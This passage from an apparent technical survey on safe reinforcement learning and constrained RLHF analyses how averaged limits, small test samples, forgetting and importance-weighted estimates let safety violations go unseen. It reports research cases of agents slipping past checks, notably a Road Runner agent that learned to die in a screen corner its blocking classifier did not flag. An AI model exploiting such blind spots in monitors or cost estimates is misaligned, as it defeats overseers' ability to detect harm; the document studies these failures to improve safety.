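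It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from rectification. The rectified models also have lower average costs, so they may simply have been pushed harder towards safety in training. Peng and colleagues present the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification alone, but for Alpaca-7B the Safe RLHF model was one that Dai and colleagues had already released. For Llama3.2-3B, Peng and colleagues trained both versions themselves, with a learning rate 2.5 times higher for the rectified one. They also used the same cost model for training and evaluation. In a separate check, mostly on other prompts, GPT-4 also ranked the rectified models first, but rated more than a quarter of their answers unsafe.

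### Whether limits on each answer are too brittle

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a rectified penalty, but they apply it to the average:

maximise J_R(π) − λ max(J_C(π) − d, 0).

For costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of 0, this penalty is max(−2.5, 0) = 0, so it does not penalize the unsafe answer. Pandit and colleagues chose this penalty deliberately, arguing that enforcing safety on every sample would require constraining the worst possible response, leading to "brittle max-violation optimization".

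That is a good argument against minimising the single worst cost, since one odd or wrongly scored answer could then determine the whole update. It is weaker against the method of Peng and colleagues, which averages max(C, 0), so that every unsafe answer contributes in proportion to its cost. Scoring errors are still a problem. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, and the reply says that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. Dai and colleagues' cost model rates this harmless reply as unsafe. Because max(C, 0) counts negative costs as zero, other answers can't offset the mistake as they could under an average limit, and training pushes the model away from a harmless answer.

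Pandit and colleagues also reduce compensation, by training a new cost model whose scores lie between 0 and 1. A harmless answer can then score no lower than 0. If unsafe answers score at least 0.5 and the limit is 0.1, at most 20 per cent of answers can be unsafe, because a larger share would push the average over the limit even if every other answer scored 0. An average limit on non-negative costs therefore bounds the share of unsafe answers, provided the scores are right.

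### Limits on every step and on the worst trajectories

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven common ways to write a safety constraint. The table lists five of them, with w_t as the limit for step t, and adds a note on where safe cases can still offset unsafe ones.

| Constraint | Formula | Room for trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
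| Expected total | E[Σ_t γ^t C(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d | between steps and between trajectories |
| Chance of any violation | P(s_t is unsafe for some t) ≤ δ | between trajectories |
| Expected cost at each step | E[C(s_t, a_t)] ≤ w_t for every t | between trajectories |
| Total in every trajectory | P(Σ_t γ^t C(s_t, a_t) ≤ d) = 1 | between steps |
| Cost at every step | P(C(s_t, a_t) ≤ w_t) = 1 for every t | none |

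The last row is the strictest, and a learner that does not know how its environment works can seldom guarantee it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, aim for the same state-wise limit with high probability. They first replace the sum of costs by the highest cost so far, M_t. Each step adds only the amount by which it exceeds that peak:

D_t = max(C_t − M_t, 0).

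If four steps have costs of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7, the increments are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the peak cost of 0.7. Idle steps add nothing, and a low-cost step can't offset a high-cost one.

Averaging can return at the next level, though. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) limits the expected peak, and its authors acknowledge that violations remain possible in deployment. If one trajectory in ten peaks at 1 and the others at 0, the expected peak is 0.1, which passes a limit of 0.1. Zhao and colleagues therefore add the variance of the peak and require

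mean + k × variance ≤ w.

In the example the variance is 0.09, so with k = 10 the left-hand side is 1.0 and the policy fails. A policy that passes keeps its peak under w with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance of any policy. With k = 10 and ψ = 0.09, this bound is 90 per cent. The guarantee becomes weak if some policy's peak hardly varies, because ψ is then close to zero and k has to be very large to keep the bound high.

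A tail constraint limits how often a trajectory's total cost, c, exceeds d:

P(c > d) ≤ δ.

Estimating this probability directly is difficult when δ is small, because only the few trajectories over the limit carry any information. A common substitute, conditional value-at-risk, limits the average cost of the worst share δ of trajectories. At δ = 0.02 it relies on two trajectories out of every hundred. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the mean and variance of all the trajectories instead. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution with variance σ² and any x > 0,

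P(c − J_C ≥ x) ≤ σ²/(σ² + x²).

Setting x = d − J_C and requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ gives

(1/δ − 1) σ² ≤ (d − J_C)², with J_C ≤ d.

For δ = 0.02, the factor 1/δ − 1 is 49, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. This also prevents a low cost on one prompt from offsetting a high cost on the other. Making the harmless answer's cost more negative lowers the mean but also increases the standard deviation, and the mean never falls even one standard deviation below zero.

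A tail limit is not always stricter than an average one. Suppose the delivery robot may exceed a cost of 100 on at most 2 per cent of trips. Always taking route B passes, because only one trip in 1,000 ends in an accident, and it would still pass if each accident cost 5,000 instead of 500. It also passes the limit on conditional value-at-risk, which is 0.5/0.02 = 25. It fails the Cantelli condition, with about 12,200 on the left and 9,900 on the right, but that condition would still allow route B on about 81 per cent of trips, compared with 20 per cent under the original limit on average cost.

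Tangri and Calliess's Cantelli method also extends the worst-case bound of Achiam and colleagues to tail limits. They tested it in three simulated environments with δ = 0.02. Violation probabilities settled at 0.002, 0.011 and 0.016, and 87 to 100 per cent of the 30 runs in each environment met the limit. The best competing method, based on conditional value-at-risk, did equally well in one environment, but met the limit in 53 per cent of runs in another and in none in the third. The added safety reduced reward. In the task where a four-legged robot must run on a limited battery, the reward was 81 with the Cantelli method, 123 with the competing method and 1,321 for an unconstrained agent.

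In two of the environments, every run ended slightly outside the Cantelli condition. Most runs still met the real limit, because Cantelli's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution and the actual costs were less extreme. The costs were still far from normally distributed. On the battery task, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have put the violation probability near one in a billion, about two million times too low.

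### Violations that cancel over training

Averaging across training rounds can also hide violations. The delivery robot met its average limit by taking route B in one round out of five. If training stops on one of those rounds, the deployed policy reaches five times the limit.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls this "cancellation of errors". Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, separate two ways of adding up violations over K rounds:

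weak: Σ_k (J_C(π_k) − d)

strong: Σ_k max(J_C(π_k) − d, 0).

After 1,000 rounds the robot's weak total is 200 × 0.4 − 800 × 0.1 = 0, while its strong total is 80. Earlier guarantees for Lagrangian methods in this setting covered only the weak total. Müller and colleagues designed a Lagrangian method whose strong total grows no faster than about √K, so the share of rounds with a violation of any given size shrinks towards zero. The method applies to problems with a finite number of states and needs a policy already known to be safely within the limit. For a racing car that must stay on the track, that policy could be to drive very slowly.

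Language models have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model is likely to meet its constraint. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves a guarantee for a related method, but the guarantee applies to a uniform mixture of all the policies from training. If a developer deployed that mixture by picking one of the policies at random for each user, some users would get a policy that violates the constraint.

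Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the instability with a simple problem in which one variable is adjusted to raise a product and the other to lower it. Ordinary updates circle the solution and move away from it, multiplying the distance to it by √(1 + α²σ²) at each step, where α is the step size and σ here measures how strongly the variables interact. With α = 0.1 and σ = 1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps. Li and colleagues instead predict the next change in both the policy and λ, and correct each update accordingly. They prove that the last policy then converges to the best permitted one if training can choose any distribution over responses. For a neural network, the last policy only gets within some distance of the best permitted one, and that distance depends on estimation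 errors and on what the network can represent.

The rectified average of Pandit and colleagues avoids the cycling in the robot example, because it lets a fixed λ produce the right mix of routes. The robot's score for taking route B on a share p of trips becomes

1 + p − λ max(0.5p − 0.1, 0).

Up to p = 0.2 there is no penalty, so the score rises with p. Above that, each further unit of p adds 1 to the score and subtracts 0.5λ, so for any λ above 2 the best policy takes route B on exactly 20 per cent of trips. More generally, if rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a fixed λ of at least R_max/ε keeps the best policy's average cost within ε of the limit. In practice Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ, so the guaranteed ε is large. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best policy for the penalised score.

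## Violations too rare to appear in the agent's own runs

Whatever form a limit takes, the training program checks it on a finite number of runs, and a rare violation may not happen in any of them. Suppose the delivery robot takes route B on every trip and the program averages the cost of 100 trips. Each trip has a 0.999 chance of ending without an accident, so the chance that all 100 do is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

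The estimated cost is therefore 0 in about nine batches out of ten, while the true cost is 0.5, five times the limit. Most of the other batches contain exactly one accident, which makes the estimate 500/100 = 5, ten times the true cost. The estimate is right on average, but no single batch of 100 trips can bring it near 0.5.

With α = 1, a clean batch lowers λ by 0.1, or leaves it at zero, and a batch with one accident raises it by 4.9. Over a very long run, the rare large increases offset the many small decreases, but a short run may contain no increases. The chance of ten clean batches in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens and λ starts at zero, it stays at zero, and the robot finishes training on route B. Choosing the best of several policies makes the problem worse, because most of the estimates are already too low.

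### What a clean record can rule out

Clean trials are still evidence about the failure rate. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, every p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The boundary lies where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

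After 100 clean trips the bound is 3 per cent, which is 30 times route B's real accident rate and would mean a cost of 15 per trip. The limit of 0.1 allows one accident in 5,000 trips, so it takes 3 × 5,000 = 15,000 clean trips to show that a policy complies. A robot that always took route B would have about 3 chances in 10 million of passing that test. But the best permitted policy, which takes B on 20 per cent of trips, would also fail 95 times out of 100. To pass even half the time, the robot would have to take route B on fewer than 5 per cent of its trips.

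The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that all have the same chance of failure, and that the tester fixes their number in advance and records every failure. Training violates the second assumption because the policy changes after each batch. 150 batches without a failure, each from a different policy, are therefore not equivalent to 15,000 trials of the final policy.

### Hazards that drop out of the data

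An agent can also make violations rare by learning to avoid them, which is the purpose of the constraint. But the agent then stops collecting data about the hazard, and a neural network that trains only on other situations can lose what it learned about it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The policy may then drift back to the hazard, and the agent's new data will show this only after another violation.

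Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, demonstrated the cycle with a game they called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill and steps left or right, with some random slippage. The reward at each step equals the player's height, but a player who goes too far right falls off. A simple policy does well by climbing to a safe height and stepping back whenever the player goes above it. A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table of values, soon learned to avoid the fall. With further training it collapsed into always moving right, and the player fell again. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the DQN settled at a constant rate of failures, although a perfect policy never drops the pole.

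A large penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because it stops affecting the network once the replay buffer has discarded the falls. Keeping all past experience only slows the process, since the falls become an ever smaller share of the data. A learner with a separate table entry for each state would not have this problem, because updates to other states would not change the entry for the cliff edge.

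Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within k steps. After each catastrophe, the program puts the preceding k states into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. It draws half of the second network's training examples from each buffer, however rare catastrophes have become. The prediction, F, then lowers the value that the DQN learns for entering a state s′:

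target = reward + best predicted value from s′ − (fear factor) × F(s′).

In Adventure Seeker, with k = 5, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed k = 20, because a warning five steps ahead came too late to save the pole. In three Atari games, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe, the method raised the score in all three. Catastrophes became rarer in Asteroids, but their rate hardly changed in Seaquest. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agent may have had a strong incentive to accept catastrophes in return for points. On the two toy tasks, they also tried simply replaying catastrophic states more often, but this did no better than the ordinary DQN.

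The method does not give a usable estimate of cost. If one state in 1,000 is dangerous, sampling half the examples from the danger buffer multiplies the odds of danger by 999, so a state with a true risk of 0.1 per cent gets a prediction of about 50 per cent. This overestimate makes the agent more careful, but it would make any comparison with a limit meaningless.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested more directly whether continued learning causes the relapses. In their version of the video game Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe. A person watched the first hours of play and blocked every such move, and a classifier that imitated the person's decisions then took over. The agent received a penalty for each attempt. Once it had mastered the game, the researchers counted how often per episode it still attempted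 a catastrophe:

| How the agent picked actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

With learning off, the remaining attempts came from random choice, and they stopped when the agent always took the most probable action. With learning on, they continued whether or not it did. The probability that the policy assigned to the catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten. The classifier blocked all these attempts, but in a companion experiment without blocking, the agent kept causing catastrophes even though the penalty was larger than any score it could get in a game.

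The experiment also shows how long it takes to collect examples of rare failures. The overseer took about 0.8 seconds per observation, and the classifier needed 120 examples of catastrophes. At first, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting the examples took about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 was one, and Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

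### Whether newer systems still forget

Those experiments used small networks and old games, but researchers still find forgetting in recent work. In *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), Sanati, Lee and colleagues measured it in every kind of deep learning they tried, even when the data came from a fixed distribution. They describe reinforcement learning as an extreme case because the policy keeps changing the data it learns from. In *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent learned to cross a grid with obstacles, trained on an empty grid until it could no longer cross the first one, then returned to the first and repeated the cycle. It forgot and relearned the crossing every time. In some runs forgetting took longer with each repetition, while in others the cycle stayed regular.

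How long an agent keeps a skill depends heavily on the data it learns from. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park a simulated car in four layouts, with 500,000 steps on each. PPO, which learns only from fresh data, forgot the first layout as soon as training on the second began. SAC, an off-policy algorithm with a replay buffer of a million steps, remembered it until about step 1.25 million, by which time new data had replaced much of the old. When the layouts alternated at random, the agents learned all four about as well as when trained on each one alone, so the networks had enough capacity.

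Constraints do not prevent forgetting either. According to *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Achiam and colleagues' method and two Lagrangian versions of PPO had lower constraint costs than algorithms designed to retain skills, but forgot more. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) measured the average forgetting of Achiam and colleagues' method at 46.6 per cent on one simulated robot and 15.1 per cent on another.

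The closest recent parallel to an avoided hazard comes from language models that fix software bugs. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) permanently stopped training on a task once a model had solved it in all eight attempts. Their training statistic counted each retired task as a success from then on. By step 450 the program had retired 48 per cent of the tasks and the statistic was 0.61, although the model averaged only 0.26 on the tasks still in training. When they tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 900 retired tasks, its average score fell from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. They described the training statistic as "by construction blind" to this loss. A cost estimate that assumes an avoided hazard is still under control would be wrong in the same way. A 9-billion-parameter model trained under the same rule lost at most 0.013 on average, so larger models may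 be less affected.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a language model after safety training, even on harmless data, can also weaken its safety behaviour, and that mixing in safety examples does not reliably prevent this.

In most of these experiments, the researchers withdrew a task on a schedule, whereas an agent that avoids a hazard may still come near it now and then, so the results are a poor basis for estimating relapse rates for hazards. But the recent work supports the mechanism Lipton and colleagues proposed, and some developers still design their systems to counter it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a network to predict falls in a four-legged robot. They keep safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers and draw a fixed share from each, so that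 the network does not forget earlier failures as falls become rare. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a similar buffer for language models, which stores the unsafe beginnings of a model's own reasoning. Such buffers can hold only failures that have already happened, so developers have to search deliberately for others.

### Testing an upper bound on held-out data

A developer can allow for missed violations by comparing the limit with an upper confidence bound on the cost instead of with the estimate. The Seldonian framework, which Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2019, builds a whole training procedure around such a bound. The developer chooses a limit d and an acceptable chance of error δ. The procedure then has four steps:

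1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Train a candidate policy on the first part, by any method.
3. Freeze the candidate, measure its cost on the second part, and compute a bound U that the true cost exceeds with probability at most δ.
4. Return the candidate if U ≤ d, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The procedure returns a policy that breaks the limit only if J_C > d and U ≤ d, which together imply J_C > U. U is chosen so that this happens with probability at most δ. The bound holds even if the candidate exploited every weakness of the first part of the data, because the second part played no role in choosing the candidate.

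The guarantee covers the procedure, not any particular policy. If training produced only unsafe candidates, at most a share δ of them would pass, but every policy that passed would be unsafe.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies this to language models. As in Safe RLHF, a learned cost model scores the answers. The test uses Student's t-distribution: with m test prompts, mean cost c̄ and standard deviation s,

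U = c̄ + t × s/√m,

where t depends on δ and m. Training uses a stricter constraint of the same form, mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so that the candidate is likely to pass. The multiple is deliberately large, because training checks the same data again and again and would otherwise produce candidates that look safer than they are.

In the first experiment, δ was 0.1 and the training set had 1,000 samples. The researchers ran the procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it never returned an unsafe model. By the 3/n rule, 30 trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 10 per cent, just enough to support the promised δ. However, the training sets were resamples of the same data, so the trials were not fully independent. Every candidate passed its test, so the experiment does not show that the test would have stopped an unsafe one.

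A second experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model, 72,000 training samples and 4,000 test samples, with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. The new method met all five, while ordinary Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Each limit had only one run. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and judged the new method's answer more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29.

The t-test assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for a large sample of moderately varied scores but fails when violations are rare. Suppose the robot always takes route B and the test consists of 1,000 trips with δ = 0.1. There is a 37 per cent chance that no accident occurs, in which case c̄ and s are both 0, so U is 0 and the policy passes. The test is supposed to pass an unsafe policy like this one at most 10 per cent of the time.

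The paper's proof also works with other bounds, such as Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range of costs. For the robot that range is 0 to 500, and the bound is

U = c̄ + 500 √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

Even with no accidents, U takes about 29 million trips to fall to 0.1. Counting accidents requires far fewer trips, because it uses the fact that each trip's cost is either 0 or 500. At 90 per cent confidence, the calculation behind the 3/n rule reaches 0.1 after about 11,500 trips without an accident.

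### Repeated tests and new prompts

If the procedure returns "No Solution Found", the developer may adjust the training and test another candidate. If ten unsafe candidates each have a 10 per cent chance of passing on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Reusing the old test data adds another problem, because earlier results on those data influence which candidates the developer chooses, so the data are no longer independent of the choice. The stricter constraint in high-confidence RLHF does not correct for this, since it accounts only for repeated looks at the training data.

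One remedy is to divide δ among the tests. With ten candidates and an overall δ of 5 per cent, each gets 0.5 per cent, and the bound from n clean trials rises from 3/n to ln(200)/n, about 5.3/n. The increase is modest, but the developer has to decide the number of tests beforehand.

*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) further loosens the correction for testing many candidates. It compares a fixed set of language-model configurations by the scores that a panel of AI judges gives their answers. The method uses 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each configuration, a score that most of its answers exceed. It then counts the answers below the floor on 2,500 fresh prompts and tests whether their true share is under 10 per cent. Each configuration gets a p-value, the chance of so few answers below the floor if the true share were 10 per cent. The smallest of the K p-values must be at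 most δ/K, the next at most δ/(K − 1), and so on until one fails. Across 500 repetitions with 24 configurations, the certified floor of the selected configuration was valid 96.4 per cent of the time, against a target of 95 per cent, and the method declined to choose in 2.4 per cent.

But a 10 per cent share is much too coarse for rare harm. To certify a failure rate below one in 1,000 at the strictest of the 24 thresholds, a configuration would need about 6,200 prompts with no failures. Shihab and colleagues stress that the guarantee concerns the judges' scores, not human safety.

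All these tests assume that deployment draws its cases from the same distribution as the test. Suppose a language model's answers have an average cost of 30 on disguised harmful requests and −1 on everything else. If disguised requests make up 1 per cent of the test prompts, the average cost is 0.3 − 0.99 = −0.69, which is under a limit of 0. If users learn that the disguise works and the share rises to 5 per cent, the average is 1.5 − 0.95 = 0.55, so the same model breaks the limit. More test data from the old distribution would make the estimate of −0.69 more precise but would not reveal this violation.

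Changing the policy has the same effect, because a new policy reaches new states. In the game Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues trained their blocking classifier until it performed well on held-out data, and at first it prevented nearly all deaths on the first level. The agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying that level. After 16 million frames of training, the agent learned to wait to be killed in the top right corner of the screen, a position that the classifier did not classify as dangerous. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

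## Importance-weighted estimates that fall when a policy avoids the logged data

Hospitals, online shops and robot operators keep logs of what an older behaviour policy, μ, did and what happened next. A developer can sometimes use such a log to estimate a new policy's constraint cost without running the policy. Importance weights adapt the log to the new policy by counting a record for more when the new policy is more likely than μ to take the logged action. The resulting estimate is right on average if the policy was chosen without looking at the log. But training can lower the estimate by making the policy avoid the actions μ took in high-cost records. Those records then drop out of the average, whether or not the alternative actions are safer.

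### How the weights work

For a single decision in state s, multiplying and dividing by μ turns the new policy's expected cost into an average over μ's actions:

Σ_a π(a|s) C(s, a) = Σ_a μ(a|s) × [π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] × C(s, a).

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w. Given n logged records with costs c_i and weights w_i, the ordinary estimator is

Ĵ_IS = (1/n) Σ_i w_i c_i.

In the log where the delivery robot used route B on 2 per cent of trips, evaluating a policy that always takes B gives each B trip a weight of 1/0.02 = 50 and each A trip a weight of 0. The expected estimate is 0.02 × 50 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is correct, whereas the log's plain average was 0.01. Accidents are still rare, though, so a log of 1,000 trips has a 98 per cent chance of containing none, in which case the estimate is 0. A single accident makes it 50 × 500/1,000 = 25.

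A trajectory's weight is the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. The world's transition probabilities appear in both and cancel, leaving the product of the action-probability ratios over all steps. The method therefore needs no model of the world, but the product can become very large. If μ chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new policy always takes the same one, a 20-step trajectory has a weight of 2²⁰, about a million, when every action matches the new policy's, and 0 otherwise.

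The self-normalised estimator divides by the total weight instead of by n:

Ĵ_SN = Σ_i w_i c_i / Σ_i w_i.

The self-normalized estimate is a weighted average of the logged costs, so it always falls within their range. It is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias vanishes as the log grows. Many methods also cap the weights, which reduces the variance but adds more bias.

Both estimators require overlap, meaning that μ(a|s) must be above zero wherever π(a|s) is. If the robot never took route C during logging, the log has no records of C, so accidents on that route add nothing to the estimate. The estimators also require that no unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome. A doctor would violate this condition by giving more of a drug to patients who look ill in ways the log omits.

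Overlap alone doesn't guarantee enough data. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example with 10,000 actions, where μ chooses uniformly and the new policy uses only the ten best. Only one record in 1,000 has nonzero weight, and its weight is 1,000. In small samples, the estimates are often extremely low or extremely high. A log restricted to ten promising actions makes the estimate much more accurate, but it contains no information about the other 9,990.

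### Ten records and a policy that avoids half of them

The ordinary estimator is unbiased for one policy when averaged over many possible logs, but training uses a single log to choose among many possible policies.

Suppose a log has ten contexts (states in which the agent makes a single decision) with one record each, and μ chose uniformly among four actions. In five contexts every action costs 1, and in the other five every action costs 0. No policy can change its cost, so every policy's true cost is 0.5. Now consider a policy that never takes the logged action in the costly contexts and takes it half the time in the harmless ones:

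| Contexts | Cost of every action | New policy's probability for the logged action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 costly | 1 | 0 | 0/0.25 = 0 |
| 5 harmless | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5/0.25 = 2 |

The weights average 1, as they should, yet both estimators read 0. Overlap holds too, because μ gave every action a probability of 0.25.

The estimator is still unbiased for this policy. If μ acted again in the same ten contexts, the policy's estimates would average 0.5 over many such logs. An estimate of 0 requires μ to have chosen the avoided action in all five costly contexts, which has probability (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. But for every log, some policy avoids the costly records, and training searches for that policy. In the earlier example of noisy estimates, the program had to try several policies and could get a low estimate only by chance, whereas here it can construct a policy with a low estimate from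 the records.

If the class of policies is small, the estimates can't go far wrong for all of them at once. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, cite a guarantee of this kind. The loss from trusting the estimates grows no faster than

(1/τ) × √(ln|Π|/n),

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and τ is the smallest probability that μ gives any action. Ten contexts with four actions allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. The expression then comes to 4 × √(13.9/10) ≈ 4.7, far above the largest possible cost, so the guarantee is empty.

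Large neural networks have the same problem, because they can fit each record in the log separately. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trace the problem to the form of the objective. Each record contributes the policy's probability for the logged action multiplied by a number that depends on the cost. If that number is positive, the objective is lowest when the probability is 0, whichever action μ happened to take. A different random draw of actions would therefore lead to a different policy, even though the best policy is the same. This happens even when μ is known exactly, as the paper's analysis assumes. Subtracting a baseline would help if it separated the best action in each state from all the others, but finding such a baseline is generally as hard as learning the value of every action.

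### Subtracting a constant

Because a policy can lower its estimate by avoiding records with positive costs, one might subtract 1 from every cost, so that costly records count as 0 and harmless ones as −1. Avoiding a costly record then no longer lowers the estimate, but putting extra weight on a harmless one does. A policy that always takes the logged action in the five harmless contexts gives each of those records a weight of 4. Its estimate is −(5 × 4)/10 = −2, or −1 after adding the 1 back, which is lower than any possible cost.

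The first policy's estimate doesn't move at all. With a constant b subtracted and then restored, the ordinary estimator becomes

b + (1/n) Σ_i w_i (c_i − b) = (1/n) Σ_i w_i c_i + b(1 − w̄),

where w̄ is the average weight. When w̄ is 1, the last term is zero for every b. The self-normalised estimator is unaffected by b in any case. Jeunen (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proves that the best choice of b gives a mean squared error at least as low as self-normalisation's once the log is large. That is a useful result for evaluating a fixed policy, but on these ten records the improved estimator also reads 0.

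Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) named this failure propensity overfitting in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. Propensities are the probabilities with which μ chose the logged actions. They pointed out that the average weight has an expected value of 1 for any fixed policy, so an average far from 1 is a warning sign. Self-normalisation uses this fact by dividing the importance-weighted estimate by the average weight.

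To test it, they took datasets in which each input has several correct labels and logged the predictions of a weak model trained on 5 per cent of the data. The learner saw only the number of wrong labels in each logged prediction. The table gives results for two datasets, TMC with 22 possible labels and LYRL with four, averaged over ten runs. The loss is the number of wrong labels per test input.

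| Estimator in training | Sign of losses | TMC: average weight | TMC: loss | LYRL: average weight | LYRL: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | positive | 0.000 | 17.3 | 0.175 | 2.40 |
| Ordinary | negative | 2.802 | 2.15 | 1.230 | 0.91 |
| Self-normalised | positive | 0.941 | 2.08 | 0.945 | 0.80 |
| Self-normalised | negative | 0.938 | 2.07 | 0.945 | 0.80 |

With positive losses on TMC, the trained policy avoided almost all of the logged data and did worse than random guessing, while the weak model that produced the log got only 3.4 labels wrong on average. Shifting the losses below zero recovered most of the lost performance, because over-weighting logged predictions with few errors is a reasonable way to learn labels. But an average weight of 2.8 would make a constraint estimate meaningless.

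Self-normalisation corrects only the total weight, which was already right in the ten-record example. The problem there was how the policy had distributed that weight across the records.

### Which contexts hold the weight

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, separate this error from the others. Let p̂(x) be the share of records in context x, W(x) the share of the total weight there, J(π, x) the policy's true expected cost in x, and ĉ(x) the weighted average of the costs logged in x. Rewritten for costs, their decomposition of the self-normalised estimate is

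Ĵ_SN = Σ_x p̂(x) J(π, x) + Σ_x [W(x) − p̂(x)] J(π, x) + Σ_x W(x) [ĉ(x) − J(π, x)].

The first sum is the policy's true cost on the contexts in the log. The middle sum arises when the weights change how much each context counts. It should be zero for a single decision or for the first step of a trajectory, because a policy can't choose which patients arrive. The third sum adds up the errors in estimating costs within each context. In the ten-record example, the first sum is 0.5, the middle one is 5 × (0 − 0.1) × 1 = −0.5, and the third is 0.

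The policy can also do harm this way. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, half of the contexts have a best action that scores −1 and a worst action that scores −5. If the logged action in one of these contexts scores −1, training moves the policy to an action that isn't in the log, which may score −5.

Longer decision problems make avoidance easier. In another of their examples, a patient can have a risky operation. It succeeds half the time and scores 1. When it fails, a long series of treatment decisions follows, and every sequence ends at −5, so the operation is worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2 on average. Ten choices between two treatments give 1,024 sequences, and a log of 500 patients can't contain them all. If a policy operates and then follows a missing sequence, every logged failure gets a weight of 0, so the policy's self-normalised estimate is 1 instead of −2.

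Liu and colleagues argue that the usual precautions are not enough. One is to evaluate the trained policy on held-out data. This works if the two halves of the log contain different random actions, but behaviour policies tend to favour the same actions in both. Suppose that in the costly contexts μ took one action 97 per cent of the time and the other three 1 per cent each. A policy that never takes the common action will give most of the costly contexts in any new log a weight of 0. If the held-out data contain five costly contexts, there is a 0.97⁵, or 86 per cent, chance that all five have a weight of 0 and the estimate is 0 again. A Seldonian test like the one in the previous section would also pass the policy in those cases if it used a t-test on these weighted costs.

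Another precaution is to add a penalty for the estimate's variance. The usual formula for the self-normalised estimator is

Σ_i w_i² (c_i − Ĵ_SN)² / (Σ_i w_i)².

For the policy that avoids the records with nonzero cost, every record with nonzero weight has a cost of 0, so the estimate and its estimated variance are both 0. A policy that copies μ has an estimated variance of 2.5/100 = 0.025. The variance penalty therefore falls on the policy whose estimate is correct. Swaminathan and Joachims also noted that propensity overfitting distorts the variance estimate, especially when losses are positive.

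A developer might instead forbid actions that μ rarely took. In the ten-record example, every action has a probability of 0.25, so any threshold that allows one action allows them all. When μ is unknown, as it is for human doctors, the developer must also estimate it from the log, and a smooth estimate can assign a moderate probability to actions that nobody took in any similar case.

### Restricting the policy to eligible actions

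Liu and colleagues' remedy, POELA, depends on which actions are in the log instead of their probabilities. An action is eligible in context x if the log contains a record of it in a context within distance r of x. After each training step, POELA sets the probability of every ineligible action to zero and rescales the rest. It still uses the self-normalised estimate and the variance penalty.

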